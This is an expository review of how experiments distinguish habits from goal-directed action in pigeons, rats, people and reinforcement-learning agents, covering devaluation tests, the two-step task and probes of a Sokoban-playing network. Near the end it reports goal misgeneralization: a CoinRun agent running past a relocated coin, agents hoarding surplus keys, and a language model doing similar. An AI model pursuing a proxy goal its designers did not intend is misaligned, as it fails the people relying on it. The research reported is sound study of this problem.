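Pigeons peck at a light that regularly comes on before food, even though they don't need to peck to get the food. In experiments by Williams and Williams, a peck at the light cancelled the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models their results, reports that only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available rewards. The others never completely stopped pecking.

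In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon a red key that cancelled the food if the bird pecked it and a white key where pecking made no difference. They matched how often food followed each key. They found that the pigeons were sensitive to the omission rule on the red key, although it didn't stop them from pecking.

Heyes and Dickinson plotted one pigeon's pecks over 40 trials. At first the bird pecked at a high rate and so lost the food every time. Because food no longer followed the light, the light stopped attracting the bird and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, so the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

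They were replying to Allen and Bekoff as part of a wider argument about when animals have beliefs and desires. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal might keep approaching food because approaching still worked often enough to sustain the belief that it works. Their example was chicks that kept approaching a food bowl and succeeded about 30% of the time. The pigeon doesn't fit this explanation, because it started pecking again after getting food for *not* pecking. One bird's record can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show why an experimenter needs to know what the animal was doing when the rewards came, as well as how many it got.

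The pigeon pecks at the light because it signals food, a response psychologists call *Pavlovian*. No reward for pecking ever trained this response, so it isn't a habit in the usual sense either. A learner with stored values for pecking and holding back should do better than the pigeon, since holding back leads to food and pecking doesn't. Persistent responding under an omission schedule is therefore good evidence that an action isn't goal-directed, but the action may be a Pavlovian response rather than a habit.

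### How much training makes a habit

The idea that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits owes much to an experiment Adams published in 1982. He rewarded rats with food for either 100 or 500 lever presses, then made some of them averse to the food. The averse rats later pressed less than rats that still liked the food if they had been rewarded for 100 presses, but about as much if they had been rewarded for 500.

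Later experiments on rats haven't always found this. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite Adams's result alongside contrary evidence from Colwill and Triola. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after eight days of training but not after two or sixteen. An experimenter who tested only after two and eight days would have concluded that practice makes actions more goal-directed. The groups had only ten or eleven rats each, so the early insensitivity may not be reliable, but it is a reason to test at more than two points in training.

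Whether an animal forms a habit may depend more on how it earns its rewards than on how many it has earned. On a *ratio schedule*, the reward depends on the number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval schedule*, a press earns a reward only after some time has passed, so pressing faster earns little extra. Watson and colleagues note that interval schedules produce habits sooner. Dickinson suggested in 1985 that an action becomes a habit when the animal no longer experiences a relation between how much it acts and how much reward it gets. This can happen after long training, because by then the animal presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press. It can also happen early in training if the schedule makes the relation weak.

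Dickinson's explanation also fits evidence that habits are harder to produce when an animal has a choice. Watson and colleagues report that rats trained on two actions with two outcomes stay sensitive to devaluation. In 2011, Klossek and colleagues found something similar in young children who earned video clips. After the children had tired of one clip, those who had trained with both actions available chose the action for the other clip. Those who had trained with one action at a time chose the two actions equally often, even though both groups had performed each action as often as the other during training.

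Training two actions with two outcomes gives the clearest comparison in a devaluation test but makes a habit less likely to form. Someone who wants to study habits might do better to train one action on an interval schedule and compare separate groups. Devaluing the outcome by feeding an animal until it is full changes how the animal feels during the test, and that change may itself bring back goal-directed control, so researchers who study habits generally prefer taste aversion.

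### Overtraining people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues were the first to report that extra practice produced habits in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits by overtraining in five experiments run between 2011 and 2016. In the first, 74 Cambridge students avoided shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. A white shape on one side of the screen meant that a shock to the wrist on that side was coming unless they pressed the pedal on the same side within three quarters of a second. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants they had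 done so, and ran nine trials without shocks, though the participants still expected shocks to the other wrist.

The students with more practice pressed more for both wrists and were no worse at withholding the useless press. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* also reports their confidence that the disconnected side was safe, which averaged 86 out of 100 after brief training and 83 after longer training. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the task may have been too easy, because participants could ignore one side of the screen. The other four experiments used a loud noise instead of the shock, a different task with rewards, and two versions of the snack experiment. None showed that more practice produced more habit. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, five times as much training made no difference either,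 though all of it took place in a single session.

Pool and colleagues ran the snack experiment at several laboratories and again found no effect of the extra days. But about two thirds of participants had barely changed their pressing for the devalued snack. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of training is enough to produce habits in this task, so extra days would add little. Gera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after repeating the experiment with brain scans.

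Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that many of these people weren't really sick of the snack. Participants know that nobody will make them eat what they earn, and they may want some for later. The researchers therefore used money. Their 107 participants earned diamonds and gold bars, then read that, because of a crisis, gold would now *reduce* their money. Most participants cut back sharply on pressing for gold (31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days). If anything, more training made people more responsive to the change.

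They also found that the less participants disliked the devalued outcome, the less they tended to change their behaviour. The correlation was 0.32 in their own data, and 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data of Pool's and Gera's groups. Given these correlations, it isn't safe to count every participant who persisted as habitual, but the correlations are too weak to show that failed devaluation explains all the persistence. Ratings of liking are a rough measure, though, and may understate the connection. The money experiment doesn't settle the dispute either, since an explicit warning about losses may make people think harder than being full does.

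Contingency degradation tests have been no more successful at showing an effect of practice. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people over three days. In the first, participants practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6. When the contingency became negative, the share of seconds in which they pressed fell from about 90% to about 40% for both responses. In the second experiment the share fell less, to just over 60%, but again by about the same amount for both. The first test block of the first experiment, taken alone, gave a hint of more habitual pressing after more practice, but the third experiment, designed to check this with a larger sample, didn't confirm it. People who kept pressing also tended to believe that pressing still produced the reward, so this mistaken belief probably explains some of their persistence.

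These results show that a few days of extra practice doesn't reliably produce habits that the standard tests detect. This doesn't mean that people lack habits, since participants usually have time to think and can easily refrain from pressing a key.

### Looking for habits directly

Some researchers have therefore given people less time to think before acting. Molinero and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which participants practised one set of responses and then had to learn a partly different set. They made more errors from the old set when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Luque and colleagues found that after three days of practice people still chose correctly when an outcome lost its value, but switching response was harder for them when they had half a second or less. The effect of practice disappeared when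 they had four seconds.

Time limits may not be essential for revealing habits in people. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that more practice produced more habitual errors in a task with several steps, which ended with a choice between the arms of a maze. The effect appeared among quick responses. The researchers expected it to depend on the sequence of steps, but it remained, slightly less reliably, when they showed only the last step. When they removed the need to switch between two contexts, they found only a trend toward the effect. So practice can produce detectable habits in people, at least when they respond quickly and have something else to keep track of.

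All these experiments improve on a test in which unchanged behavior counts as evidence of habit. Watson and colleagues explain that an animal may fail to respond to devaluation because it is confused, hasn't learned which rewards its actions produce, or is trying things out once the rewards stop. The experiment may also have too few animals to detect a real difference. A more convincing test would show that a particular situation triggers a particular action.

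Turner and colleagues (2024) developed such a test for rats in *Stimulus control of habits*. One signal meant that the first lever would earn a reward, and another meant that the second lever would. Both levers earned the same reward. After the reward lost its value, the rats kept pressing the lever that matched the signal. A confused rat might also have kept pressing, but it would have had no reason to choose the matching lever.

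This argument still has a gap, because the rat might use a signal to work out which lever currently works and so make a goal-directed choice. Devaluation helps to close the gap, since a rat that pressed for the reward should have pressed less once the reward was worthless. In a second experiment, Turner and colleagues made one signal less reliable during the last three training sessions, so that pressing its lever earned rewards only half the times the signal appeared. They then found evidence of goal-directed control, which suggests that the test can distinguish the two kinds of control rather than classifying every well-trained action as a habit.

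## What each kind of learner is predicted to do

An experimenter who knows how an agent chooses can predict how it will respond to devaluation. Reinforcement learning describes several ways of choosing precisely enough to make such predictions. Some of them lead to the same prediction for the standard test and to different predictions only when the test is changed slightly.

A small example shows the differences. An agent can press button A or button B. A always opens room 1, where food arrives 80% of the time. B always opens room 2, where sugar arrives 50% of the time. Food and sugar are each worth 1 to the agent, and the rooms are worth nothing. The agent has tried both buttons many times and is now *greedy*, meaning it always picks the action with the higher current value.

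### Stored values

A model-free learner keeps one number for each button, Q(A) and Q(B). After each press it updates the number for the button it pressed:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose α is 0.1 and Q(A) is 0.8. A press that brings food raises Q(A) to 0.82, and a press that brings nothing lowers it to 0.72. Food comes four times out of five, so the rises and falls cancel on average and Q(A) stays around 0.8. For the same reason, Q(B) stays around 0.5.

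Suppose food becomes worthless while the agent is away from the buttons. Q(A) is still 0.8, so the agent presses A. If the test delivers the food, each press earns a reward of 0 and reduces the stored value by a tenth, to 0.72, 0.648, 0.583, 0.525 and then 0.472. After five presses Q(A) is below Q(B) and the agent switches. Over a hundred presses the agent would mostly avoid A, so an experimenter who looked only at the average might call it goal-directed.

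Withholding the food only partly solves this, because a learner that is still updating treats a press that brings no food as a reward of 0 and gives up A after the same five presses. But an identical learner whose food was still worth 1 would give up A just as fast, which is why the comparison with a valued outcome matters. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can also switch off updating during the test.

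When reward comes only after several steps, the rule needs another term. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard version, called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The agent takes action a in situation s and arrives in situation s′. The term "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest stored value among the actions available in s′, and it serves as an estimate of future reward. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later reward count for less.

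This version can mislead the experimenter. Suppose she devalues the food by serving it in room 1 until the stored value of that room falls to zero. Q(A) hasn't changed, because the agent hasn't pressed A. But as soon as the agent presses A and enters room 1, Q(A) falls, even if no food arrives. To prevent this, she has to end each test trial at the press or stop the agent from learning.

### Predicting outcomes at the moment of choice

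A model-based learner computes an action's value only when it needs to choose. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, write the calculation, without a discount, as:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R(s′) is the reward for arriving there. The sum covers every situation that might come next, and the learner applies the same equation again to find what it could gain from each one. In the example, A is worth 0.8 times the value of food and B is worth 0.5 times the value of sugar. When food is worth 0, A is worth 0 and B is still worth 0.5, so the learner presses B on the first trial of the test.

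Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that these two calculations explain the two kinds of control in animals. Habits would come from stored values, and goal-directed actions from a search through predicted outcomes. They cited experiments with brain-damaged rats to argue that the two systems are separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain, or to its dopamine supply stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex were insensitive to it even after moderate training.

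Daw and colleagues suggested that when the two systems disagree, the brain relies on whichever is less uncertain about the action's value. Search makes good use of limited experience because one new fact affects every value that depends on it, but each further step of the search adds error. Stored values need more experience to become accurate, but looking one up adds no error.

In the simulations, search controlled lever pressing early in training, and stored values took over later. Search kept control of going to the tray, the last action before the food, because that action is only one step from the reward. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods, because the agent had less experience with each and its stored values stayed unreliable. That fits the finding that rats trained with two actions and two foods remain sensitive to devaluation. The evidence about the tray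 is weaker, since the difference in rats was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups.

Daw and colleagues also suggest a new explanation of incentive learning, in which tasting a food in the new state makes the search system more certain and so puts it in control. If they are right, rats whose stored-value system no longer works shouldn't need to taste the food first, whereas the usual account predicts that they still would.

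If control can pass from one system to the other, an agent that persists after long training may still be able to predict the outcome of its action, even though its choice in that test didn't depend on the prediction.

### Predictions stored in advance

An agent can pass a devaluation test without searching ahead at all. It could use a *successor representation*, a stored prediction of which states or outcomes follow each action, which it combines with their current values when it chooses. If M(a, x) is the number of times the agent expects to reach x after action a, then:

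Q(a) = Σ M(a, x)R(x)

The example needs only two rows of predictions, leaving out the discount.

| Action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Food | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

When food drops to 0, the value of A is 0.8 × 0 = 0 and the value of B is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The successor learner switches to B at once, like the model-based learner. *Reward Bases* points out that recomputing values after a change in reward is trivial once the agent has stored these predictions.

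The agent learns its predictions from experience. Each time it moves from s to s′, it updates its prediction for every x:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

The term 1(s′ = x) is 1 if the agent has just arrived in x and 0 otherwise. The rule is the same as the one for stored values, but with arrivals in place of rewards. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues from this similarity that choices that look model-based may come from much the same computations as model-free learning.

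A different change separates the successor learner from the model-based one. Suppose the experimenter restores the value of food and swaps what the rooms provide. Room 1 now gives sugar 50% of the time and room 2 gives food 80% of the time. She places the agent directly in the rooms to learn this, so it never presses a button.

The model-based learner can work out that A leads to room 1, now worth 0.5, and B leads to room 2, now worth 0.8, so it switches to B. The successor learner has updated its predictions for the rooms but not its rows for A and B, so it still values A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, and it presses A. It has learned where the food now is, but its choice doesn't reflect this, which counts against it on the first of the five requirements, that an agent's action changes when its factual beliefs change.

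More practice might not correct the mistake. As the successor learner keeps pressing A, its value for A falls towards 0.5, which is also its outdated value for B. A greedy learner could therefore keep pressing A indefinitely, and would discover the improvement in room 2 only if it sometimes tried B.

These predictions depend on what the learner treats as a state. If it tracked only the rooms and attached a reward to each, the swap would change what the rooms were worth, and the learner would switch to B immediately. This complicates testing a trained network, because nobody chose what the network treats as a state.

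In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested how people respond to the two kinds of change. Participants learned which states followed one another and which rewards came at the end. They then started from the middle of the sequence and learned either that the rewards had changed or that the middle states now led somewhere else. Finally, they chose between the original starting points. They revised their preferences after both kinds of change, but more after a change in rewards. A pure successor learner wouldn't have revised its preferences at all when the middle states led somewhere else, so Momennejad and colleagues favoured a mixture of stored predictions and something more flexible.

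A model-based learner could also find the second kind of change harder if it learned transitions more slowly than rewards, because it wouldn't have finished learning the change. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. An experimenter can guard against incomplete learning by checking, before the final choice, that the agent knows what each room now contains.

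### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives each agent only one change to respond to. The *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is popular because it produces hundreds of informative choices. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the original design, in which A leads to room 1 on 70% of trials and to room 2 on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. Each room offers two further options, and the chance of a reward from each drifts between 25% and 75%. Researchers look at how often the agent repeats its choice of A or B on the next trial.

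Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the agent has a learning rate of 0.1 and values both rooms at 0.5. It presses A, lands unexpectedly in room 2 and wins a reward. A simple model-free learner raises Q(A) from 0.5 to 0.55 and becomes more likely to press A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of room 2 to 0.55. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.535, so it becomes more likely to press B.

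| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats more | Repeats more |
| Common transition, no reward | Repeats less | Repeats less |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats more | Repeats less |
| Rare transition, no reward | Repeats less | Repeats more |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns, and many researchers have concluded that people both plan and act from habit. Brain recordings from two macaques fit this view. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports neurons that tracked each kind of value. It also reports that in one region, the estimated values of the first options flipped after a rare transition.

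However, the task can't distinguish a model-based learner from a successor learner. The 70% and 30% probabilities never change, so storing them in advance works just as well as looking ahead.

Planning also brings no extra reward in the original version of the task, so an agent that could plan would have little reason to do so. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the model-free agent won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%, while choosing at random would win on 50%. Akam and colleagues therefore also simulated a simpler version, in which common transitions happened 80% of the time. One room gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped occasionally. In this version, the model-based agent won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

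### Habits that look like planning

In the simpler version, however, the model-free agent also showed the planner's pattern. When this agent strongly favoured one button, that button was usually the better one. Choosing the better button makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare transitions more frequent, and a planner repeats its choice after exactly these trials. The model-free agent also repeated its choice after them, but only because it already favoured that button. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect by adding a term to the analysis for whether the agent had chosen the better button.

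That correction doesn't help with more elaborate habits. Akam and colleagues built an agent that used the last reward as a cue. After a reward in room 1 it pressed A, and after a reward in room 2 it pressed B. If it got no reward, it pressed the other button in each case. It learned these four responses by ordinary model-free learning and never learned where either button led, but it strongly showed the planner's pattern. Earlier trials can distinguish the two agents, because they affected the model-based agent's choices but not this agent's, which depended only on the last trial.

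Another agent was harder to distinguish from the model-based agent. It kept a running estimate of which room was better and had a fixed response for each case. It earned about as much as the model-based agent, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a mathematical model of each to the choices, but this works only if the researcher has thought of the right alternative.

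*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a more direct solution, which is to reverse the transition probabilities from time to time. A fixed rule such as "reward in room 1, so press A" then stops working, while a planner can still adapt. The reversals also make the task harder. When Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tried such a version on people in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, it was too complex for most of them.

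### Planning that looks like habit

A planner can also be mistaken for a model-free learner. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that people may plan whole sequences of actions and then carry them out without paying attention along the way. Suppose someone decides to press A and then take the left-hand option, whichever room she ends up in. She reaches room 2 and wins. Since she ignored the room, she learns only that this sequence led to a reward, so she repeats it. Her choices look model-free, even though she picked the sequence for the outcome she expected.

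Morris and Cushman point out that this explanation works only if every win looks the same. When all rewards are shown as the same picture of money, a person can learn that a sequence leads to "a win" without knowing which room the win came from. They replaced the win or loss with scores from −5 to 5, which encourages people to keep track of each final option separately. In two experiments, people still showed the model-free pattern and signs of choosing whole sequences. Dezfouli and Balleine were right that people plan in sequences, but that doesn't explain all the apparently model-free choices.

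Someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can also seem to act from habit. Suppose she thinks the most recent transition shows where a button now leads. After pressing A and winning in room 2, she expects A to lead there again, so she presses it. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-based agent that gave too much weight to the latest transition, and its choices shifted towards the model-free pattern.

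Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that this happens a lot. According to their account in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they were studying something else when they got results that neither kind of learning could explain, and they suspected that their participants were confused. When they rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared. A later attempt with the same story and more participants found the usual mixture of both kinds of learning, so better instructions don't always remove the signs of model-free learning.

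Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues instead told people almost nothing about the task. Their 67 healthy volunteers started with a clear model-free pattern, and after three sessions of 300 trials only 10 showed model-based control. Explaining the task's structure then strongly increased model-based control. The researchers also tested three model-based learners with mistaken beliefs about the task, and all three fitted the early choices worse than the standard models did. Misunderstanding therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the early choices, although people could have been confused in ways that nobody simulated.

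In the first session, the volunteers took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They had evidently learned something about what usually followed each choice, but their first choices showed no clear sign of it. A test can therefore show that an agent has information about its actions' consequences without showing that it uses that information to make decisions. The effect of the instructions also makes a result hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was told, including when the agent is a language model.

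### Habits that store no values

Everything so far has treated habits as stored values. Miller and colleagues dispute this, as Morris and Cushman acknowledge. On their view, a habit records only how often the agent has taken an action in a situation. A simple rule for the strength of a habit, H, is:

H(a) ← H(a) + α[c(a) − H(a)]

Here c(a) is 1 if the agent has just taken action a and 0 if it took another. Reward doesn't appear in the rule, so such a habit couldn't lead the agent to food by itself. Some other kind of control has to select the action often enough for the habit to form.

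Both accounts predict that the agent will persist in a devaluation test without feedback. Their predictions differ if the worthless food is delivered. The learner with stored values gives up A after five presses. In a learner controlled by habit strength alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, 20 consecutive presses of A raise H(A) from zero to about 0.88, and five more presses for worthless food raise it to about 0.93. A test with feedback is therefore a good way to separate these two accounts of habit, although it is usually a mistake when the aim is to separate habits from goal-directed actions.

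Results from the two-step task offer some support for Miller and colleagues. People tend to repeat their first choice from the last trial whatever followed it, and Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that models with this tendency fitted their data better. A habit without values would raise repetition in all four rows of the earlier table, but it wouldn't produce the extra repetition after rewards that researchers count as model-free. That could explain why Gillan and colleagues found no relation between people's model-free scores and their persistence after devaluation. But people might also repeat a choice because it takes less effort than deciding again, so the tendency is only weak evidence of habit.

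### The predictions side by side

The table below shows what each learner should do when it acts alone. It assumes that the agent has registered any change in the value of food and doesn't update during the no-feedback test. "Free outcomes" refers to contingency degradation, and assumes that the learner stores a value or prediction for doing nothing as well as for acting. Each row describes a way of choosing. A network's training method doesn't settle which row it belongs in, because some networks learn to plan without being built to.

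| Learner | Food worthless, no feedback | Food worthless, with feedback | Rooms' outcomes swapped | Free outcomes added | Two-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Switches to B at once | Switches to B at once | Switches to B | Acts less as it learns the new contingency | Response to reward depends on the transition |
| Model-free, stored values | Stays with A | Switches after five presses | Stays with A | Acts less as the stored values converge | Repeats after reward, whatever the transition |
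| Successor representation | Switches to B at once | Switches to B at once | Stays with A | Acts less as its predictions change | Looks model-based |
| Habit without values | Stays with A | Stays with A | Stays with A | Keeps acting | Repeats whatever happened |

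## Testing a neural network trained by reinforcement

A rat keeps learning throughout an experiment, but most neural networks stop learning when training ends because their weights are no longer adjusted. If an experimenter then makes food worthless, nothing changes inside the network unless it receives the new value. The meaning of a pass depends on whether she puts that value in the network's input, lets the network encounter the worthless food and store the experience in its memory, or trains it further on the food alone.

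### Three ways to devalue an outcome

Some networks receive a goal or a set of values along with their view of the surroundings. Suppose the agent with two buttons, where A usually brings food and B sometimes brings sugar, also receives two numbers for what food and sugar are currently worth. The experimenter sets the number for food to 0 and watches the next press. The agent doesn't have to learn anything to respond to the change, so relearning during the test isn't a concern. But the network can use these numbers only if they varied during training, and then it may have learned to press B whenever it receives a 0 for food and a 1 for sugar, which would still be a habit, only with a more complicated trigger. To rule this out, the experimenter should test combinations of values that were kept out of training. Two outcomes offer too few combinations for this, so it is better to use many outcomes.

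Giving the network memory allows a test closer to what happened to the rats. A *recurrent network* passes some of its internal activity from one step to the next, so earlier events can affect later choices even when the weights stay the same. For example, *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* trained recurrent networks on a family of related choice problems, then tested them on four options whose payoffs kept drifting. The weights were fixed during the test, so the networks could adapt only through their internal activity.

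With such a network, the experimenter can place the agent in room 1, deliver food there a few times with a reward of 0, and return the agent to the buttons. This works only if the network receives the reward as an input and its memory lasts until the test. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, cleared their networks' memory after every 100 trials of one task, so devaluation and testing would have to fit within the same 100 trials. Withholding the food during the test doesn't remove feedback, because the reward input always holds some number, and the agent can learn from a 0 after a press that it earned nothing. The first press after devaluation is therefore the best measure. The experimenter can save the network's state just before that press and repeat it as often as she likes, which is impossible with a rat.

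Memory can take other forms. The agent in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* chooses its goal by sampling from remembered views of the places that gave the most reward, so devaluing an outcome would require changing those memories.

Further training follows a design described by Carvalho and colleagues, with a learning phase, a relearning phase and a test. Once the agent has learned to press the buttons, the experimenter starts it in room 1 and trains it there with worthless food. She then fixes the weights and returns the agent to the buttons. If it switches to B, it may have combined two things it learned separately, as the Cambridge rats seem to have done.

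But a model-free learner can pass this test too, because many training procedures store past experience and replay it. Suppose the food arrives only after the agent enters room 1. When the procedure replays an old press of A, it moves the stored value of A towards the value of room 1, which is now zero. With the same learning rate as before, five replays have the same effect as five presses for worthless food, so the agent switches to B even though it hasn't pressed A since the food lost its value. The experimenter should therefore switch off replay or clear the stored experience.

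Training in room 1 can also accidentally disturb the choice at the buttons, because the network uses many of the same weights for both. Schulz and Scheuber point out that researchers can copy a machine exactly, unlike a person, and compare it with a copy that missed the relevant experience. A good comparison here is a copy that received the same amount of training, but with worthless sugar. If both networks press A less, the extra training has probably just disrupted them.

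### What the label "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes how a training procedure adjusts a network's weights, not what the trained network computes when choosing an action. If predicting outcomes earns more reward, model-free training may well produce a network that predicts them.

Wang and colleagues (2018) gave an early example in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They used a model-free procedure to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. After they fixed the weights, the network's choices followed the model-based pattern.

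*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* describes a similar set-up, with the same probabilities as the simpler version of the task that Akam and colleagues simulated. The network has 48 units and receives its current position, last action and last reward. The better room has a 2.5% chance of changing on each trial, so the network has to infer which room is currently better from recent rewards.

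In this set-up, each button's usual destination never changes. A network could therefore keep track of which room is better and store one response for each room, like the most elaborate habit that Akam and colleagues simulated. Moskovitz and colleagues made this strategy harder by giving the buttons' usual destinations a 5% chance of swapping on each trial. The network received an input that indicated the current arrangement. With some settings, their agent still showed the planner's pattern. One response for each room no longer works in this version, but four stored responses would, one for each combination of arrangement and better room. A stricter test would use an arrangement absent from the network's training.

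### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Because different computations can produce the same choices, some researchers have looked inside the network. The agent they have studied most plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues built a recurrent network for such puzzles. It performs several rounds of computation before each move but has no built-in model of the game. It played well, and it did better with extra time to compute, as a planner would. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether a network of this kind plans. To count as planning, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences,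 and act on them.

The researchers first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from which direction it would next do so. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

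The routes also improved when the agent had more time to compute. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. During training, the plans became readable around when the agent began to solve more puzzles if given this extra time.

The most persuasive evidence comes from altering the plans. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added to the network's activity the patterns that the probe associated with never stepping on the short route's squares and with starting down the long route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. In levels where the agent had to push a box along one of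 two routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%. They made the 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

These results are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent seemed to abandon a route that wouldn't work. Later work supports the claim that it evaluates plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar network and found that the strength of its internal activity helps determine which of several competing routes the network keeps.

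These experiments did not include a devaluation test, and the agent would probably fail one. If an experimenter decided that one of the four targets no longer counted, the network would go on planning routes to it, because it has no input that could carry this information. The agent can work out what its pushes will do, but training has fixed what it tries to achieve, so failing the test would not show that it doesn't plan. For a fair test, the experimenter would first have to train a version of the agent that receives the current value of each target.

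### The agent that ran past the coin

An experimenter can also be wrong about which outcome an agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

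The coin hadn't lost its value, so this behavior isn't necessarily a habit, even though it looks like one. Moving the coin separated getting it from reaching the end of the level, which had always happened together in training. The agent may have been pursuing the end of the level, so that its running was goal-directed but toward an outcome the designers didn't intend. Or the scenery may have triggered running to the right. An experimenter could try to tell these apart by putting the end of the level on the left, although an agent that had never needed to run left might fail for lack of skill.

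If she had devalued the coin instead, the agent would probably have kept running right, and she might have called it habitual without discovering what goal it was pursuing. Separating the possible outcomes before devaluing one of them helps avoid this mistake. Variety in training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it.

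Another of their experiments comes closer to devaluation. An agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were more keys than chests, but the agent tended to collect the surplus keys even though these didn't lead to reward. This resembles the language model GPT-OSS-20B picking up keys it didn't need, but here the researchers know the attraction arose in training, where keys had always led to reward.

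### Longer training and slower change

Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent in which habits develop during training. It has two recurrent networks. A control network chooses the actions, and a default network learns to imitate it while paying a penalty for complexity. The control network in turn pays a penalty for departing from the default. Training maximizes:

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) measures how complex the default policy is, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy π departs from it. λ sets the weight of the two penalties. The default network learns simple, frequent behaviour, and the control network overrides it when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

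The researchers trained one such agent to move around a grid with two possible goals. An input indicated the current goal, which was in one corner 90% of the time and in the opposite corner 10% of the time. After 30,000 episodes, the agent went to the rarer goal whenever the input indicated it. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent ignored the input and went to the usual corner. The experiment shows that the choice of corner depended on the control network, but not that the complete agent could handle a goal it had never encountered.

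In another simulation, pressing a lever earned 1 point half the time, and doing something else always earned 0.1 points. The agent trained on this for 100 to 2,000 trials. Pressing then stopped earning points, and after 750 more trials the researchers measured how often the agent still pressed. It pressed more often the longer it had originally trained. Removing the default network weakened this effect.

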